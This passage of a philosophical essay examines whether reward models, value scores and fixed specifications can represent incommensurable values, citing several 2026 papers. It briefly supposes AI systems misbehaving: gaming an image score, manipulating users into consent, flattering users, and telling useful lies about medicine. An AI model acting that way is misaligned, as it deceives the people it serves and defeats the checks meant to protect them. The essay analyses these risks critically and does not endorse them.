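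If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent.

Now suppose raters split evenly between the museum's still life, A, and the bronze, B, and also between B and the slightly improved still life, A+. But when they see the two still lifes side by side, 95 per cent prefer A+. No set of scores can fit all three results, because the even splits require A and A+ to have the same score as B, while the 95 per cent preference requires A+ to score higher than A by the natural logarithm of 95/5, which is about 2.94.

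A reward model will still produce scores, because training looks for the best available fit. If raters judge each pair equally often, the best fit scores A+ about 0.66 above B and A about 0.66 below B. The model then predicts that 66 per cent of raters will prefer A+ to B, when half do, and that 79 per cent will prefer A+ to A, when 95 per cent do. A system that follows these scores will always choose the improved still life over the bronze, although the raters' choices between the two gave it no reason to.

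The votes could come out this way even if no rater finds the two works incomparable. Half the raters may strongly prefer still lifes and the other half bronzes. Everyone notices the improvement, but it isn't big enough to change the votes of those who prefer bronzes. Each rater could then have a complete ranking that a single set of scores fits very well, and the problem would come only from pooling the two groups' votes. The same votes could also come from people who all find the works incomparable and choose between them at random. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask the same people again, or ask them how they chose.

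*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) mentions the result that a reward model in effect uses a Borda rule when it has no information about which group a rater belongs to. A Borda rule ranks options by how often they win against the others. In our example, A+ wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons on average, B wins 50 per cent and A wins 27.5 per cent, which is the same order as the fitted scores.

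A developer could instead learn a separate score for each value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for texts, using a ranking formula that reduces to the one above when there are only two items. For each value, such as benevolence, language models compare texts and judge which expresses it more strongly. This works better than asking the models for a score directly. Several models judging the same text disagreed about whether it supported or opposed the value 48 per cent of the time when they scored it directly, and 29 per cent of the time when the scores came from rankings.

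Separate scores represent several values, but somebody still has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The scores also measure how strongly a text *expresses* a value, not how valuable the text is, so a greetings card may score higher for benevolence than *Middlemarch* even if it is less valuable.

### A score for the burned canvas

Developers can apply the same method to pictures. They collect people's choices between pairs of images and train a program to predict the scores from the images alone. The program can then score a picture that nobody has seen.

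Suppose a camera in the painter's studio photographed the finished canvas, and a program of this kind gave it a very high score before a fire destroyed the canvas, the camera and the score. The score would be a prediction that people would choose this picture over most others if they saw it. Scoring pictures this way is close to applying a capacity theory of aesthetic value, with the sampled raters in place of Hume's true judges. As in such theories, the fire makes no difference to the value assigned, because the program's only input is the picture.

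But the raters may be poor judges. Someone who sees hundreds of pairs in an afternoon, for a few seconds each, hasn't experienced any of the pictures correctly and completely, as Beardsley requires. Raters may well prefer a picture of a kitten to a Chardin under these conditions. If Picasso's friends had been the raters in 1907, the program would have learned to give the *Demoiselles* a low score. Developers could choose better raters and give them more time, but they would then need some idea of who judges pictures well, which they couldn't get from the program.

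The program also uses only the image to score a picture. A perfect copy gets the same score as the original, so if part of a painting's value lies in what the painter achieved, the score leaves that part out. And if developers train another system to make pictures with high scores, that system may learn to produce features that raise the score without making anyone like the picture more. The score is useful evidence of what people would like, but a high score doesn't make a picture good.

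### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 treat values. It found that 79 per cent of them neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in their place, 87 per cent relied on maximising utility in some form, and 91 per cent didn't identify whose values they were referring to.

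These figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four influential papers about training systems with human feedback and collected others that cited them, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample dealt with preferences. Still, strikingly few of the papers explained what they meant by values. One of the four starting papers was more careful than most. It said that its model was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

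Smart and colleagues also asked whether each paper assumed monism or pluralism, but the annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time, so we can't conclude much about which view is more common. The disagreement may be partly due to the definition of pluralism, which combines the view that several things are good in themselves with the view that values are culturally relative. Ross held the first view without the second. Conversely, someone could think that people in every culture ultimately value only pleasure but get it from very different things.

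They also say that anyone who trains a model to maximise preferences is committed to a monist view of value. This doesn't follow, since the single number the model maximises may be a weighted sum of several goods.

### Can a fixed rule cope with incommensurable values?

Other critics object to using a single number at all. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a general AI system shouldn't have a utility function, because such functions run into difficulty when objectives don't reduce to one another. Spizzirri (2026) extends the criticism in *The Specification Trap* to any fixed specification of values, including a written list of principles. If Berlin is right that some values have no common measure, there is no correct weighting for engineers to find. A principle like "be helpful and harmless" doesn't supply one, because it only names two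 aims that can conflict.

The obvious reply is that a specification can leave some options unranked. It can tell the system to discard any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and to treat the rest as incomparable. Spizzirri accepts that this represents plural values, but thinks it only postpones the problem, because the system still has to pick one of the remaining options when it acts. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He thinks that a hidden weighting brings back the common measure, that an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to be aligned with human values, and that people can't answer every question a busy system might ask.

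An arbitrary choice isn't always a failure, though. Raz would allow a museum to just pick one of two eligible works, and neither the museum nor an AI system choosing for it would abandon its values by doing so.

Spizzirri's argument is stronger when many people use the same system. Councils that choose arbitrarily between a fresco and a pain clinic may choose differently, but if a thousand councils consult a system that always breaks ties in favour of frescoes, a thousand towns will have no clinic. The designer can reduce this danger by having the system choose at random or refer only the important cases to the councils.

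He argues that the trap is "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and recommends systems whose values keep developing. But revision doesn't solve the problem of incommensurable values, because updating a system's values can't produce a correct weighting if none exists, and the system still has to choose one option at a time.

Revision is a much better answer to another of his worries, that concepts change as AI systems change the world. Suppose designers teach a system to act only with a user's consent, by which they mean explicit approval. If the system later becomes good at winning trust, users may approve things they would once have refused, and the rule will no longer protect what the designers cared about. This is a good reason to keep a specification open to revision, but it would be just as good a reason if consent were the only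 thing that mattered.

Current systems also may not follow any consistent ranking. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models on three dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. In one, a system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. Changing only the wording changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas.

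Some of this might be harmless if the options are incomparable. Libert and colleagues count it against a model if it chooses each option about half the time, but a museum could choose between the still life and the bronze the same way. It is harder to excuse a model that intervenes over a small leak, waits over a larger one and intervenes over an even larger one. Incomparability between obeying instructions and preventing harm doesn't explain that pattern, since only the amount of harm has changed.

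### Many goods and many people

Research on "pluralistic alignment" is mostly concerned with disagreement among people. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three common versions of pluralistic alignment. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the burned canvas was good. An "Overton" chatbot sets out the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" one can answer as a hedonist or as a follower of Moore when the user asks it to. A "distributional" one gives each answer as often as people in some population do, so if 60 per cent of them think the canvas was good, it says so 60 per cent of the time.

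None of these shows how many basic goods there are. If everyone in a town were a hedonist, a chatbot could represent all their opinions with a single answer, yet pluralism about value might still be true. And a designer who builds a system for one person may still have to account for that person's love of beauty, loyalty to friends and dislike of pain. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates the two issues by distinguishing how well a system's objective captures what somebody wants from whose wants count. A system can do well in one respect and badly in the other.

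Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a system may represent many views overall and still tell each user what they already think. Such a system would tell a hedonist that the canvas was worthless and a follower of Moore that its loss was a tragedy, without telling either of them that the question is disputed. Vishwarupe and colleagues would like systems to make such disagreements visible, and to change their answers in response to a good argument but not merely because a user is annoyed.

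Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that representing people's values shouldn't be the main aim. People often hold values that damage their own societies, such as tolerance of bribery, and they often reward flattery although they say they want the truth. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train systems to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Within those limits, systems could adapt to different people and cultures.

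They treat honesty as a limit rather than as one good to weigh against others, because a system that cared only about results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate a medicine's benefits so that patients kept taking it. Yet they let practical considerations decide how strictly developers enforce the limit. For example, a system may help write a one-sided sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

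This is a reasonable objection to copying whatever people happen to prefer, but not to value pluralism. Someone who thinks that beauty, knowledge and pleasure are all basic goods can accept the whole proposal. Kazeev and Phan don't try to say which things are good in themselves. Where people disagree about which results to aim for, they leave the choice above the floor.

So their proposal gives a system only limited guidance about art. If an amateur poet asks what her poem is worth, a system that depends on her approval may tell her it is as good as Keats. Under their rules, it couldn't say this if its own estimate of the poem were lower. But it would still have to decide how much the poem's wit makes up for its clumsy rhythm, and it can't work that out from accuracy, honesty and respect for the law.
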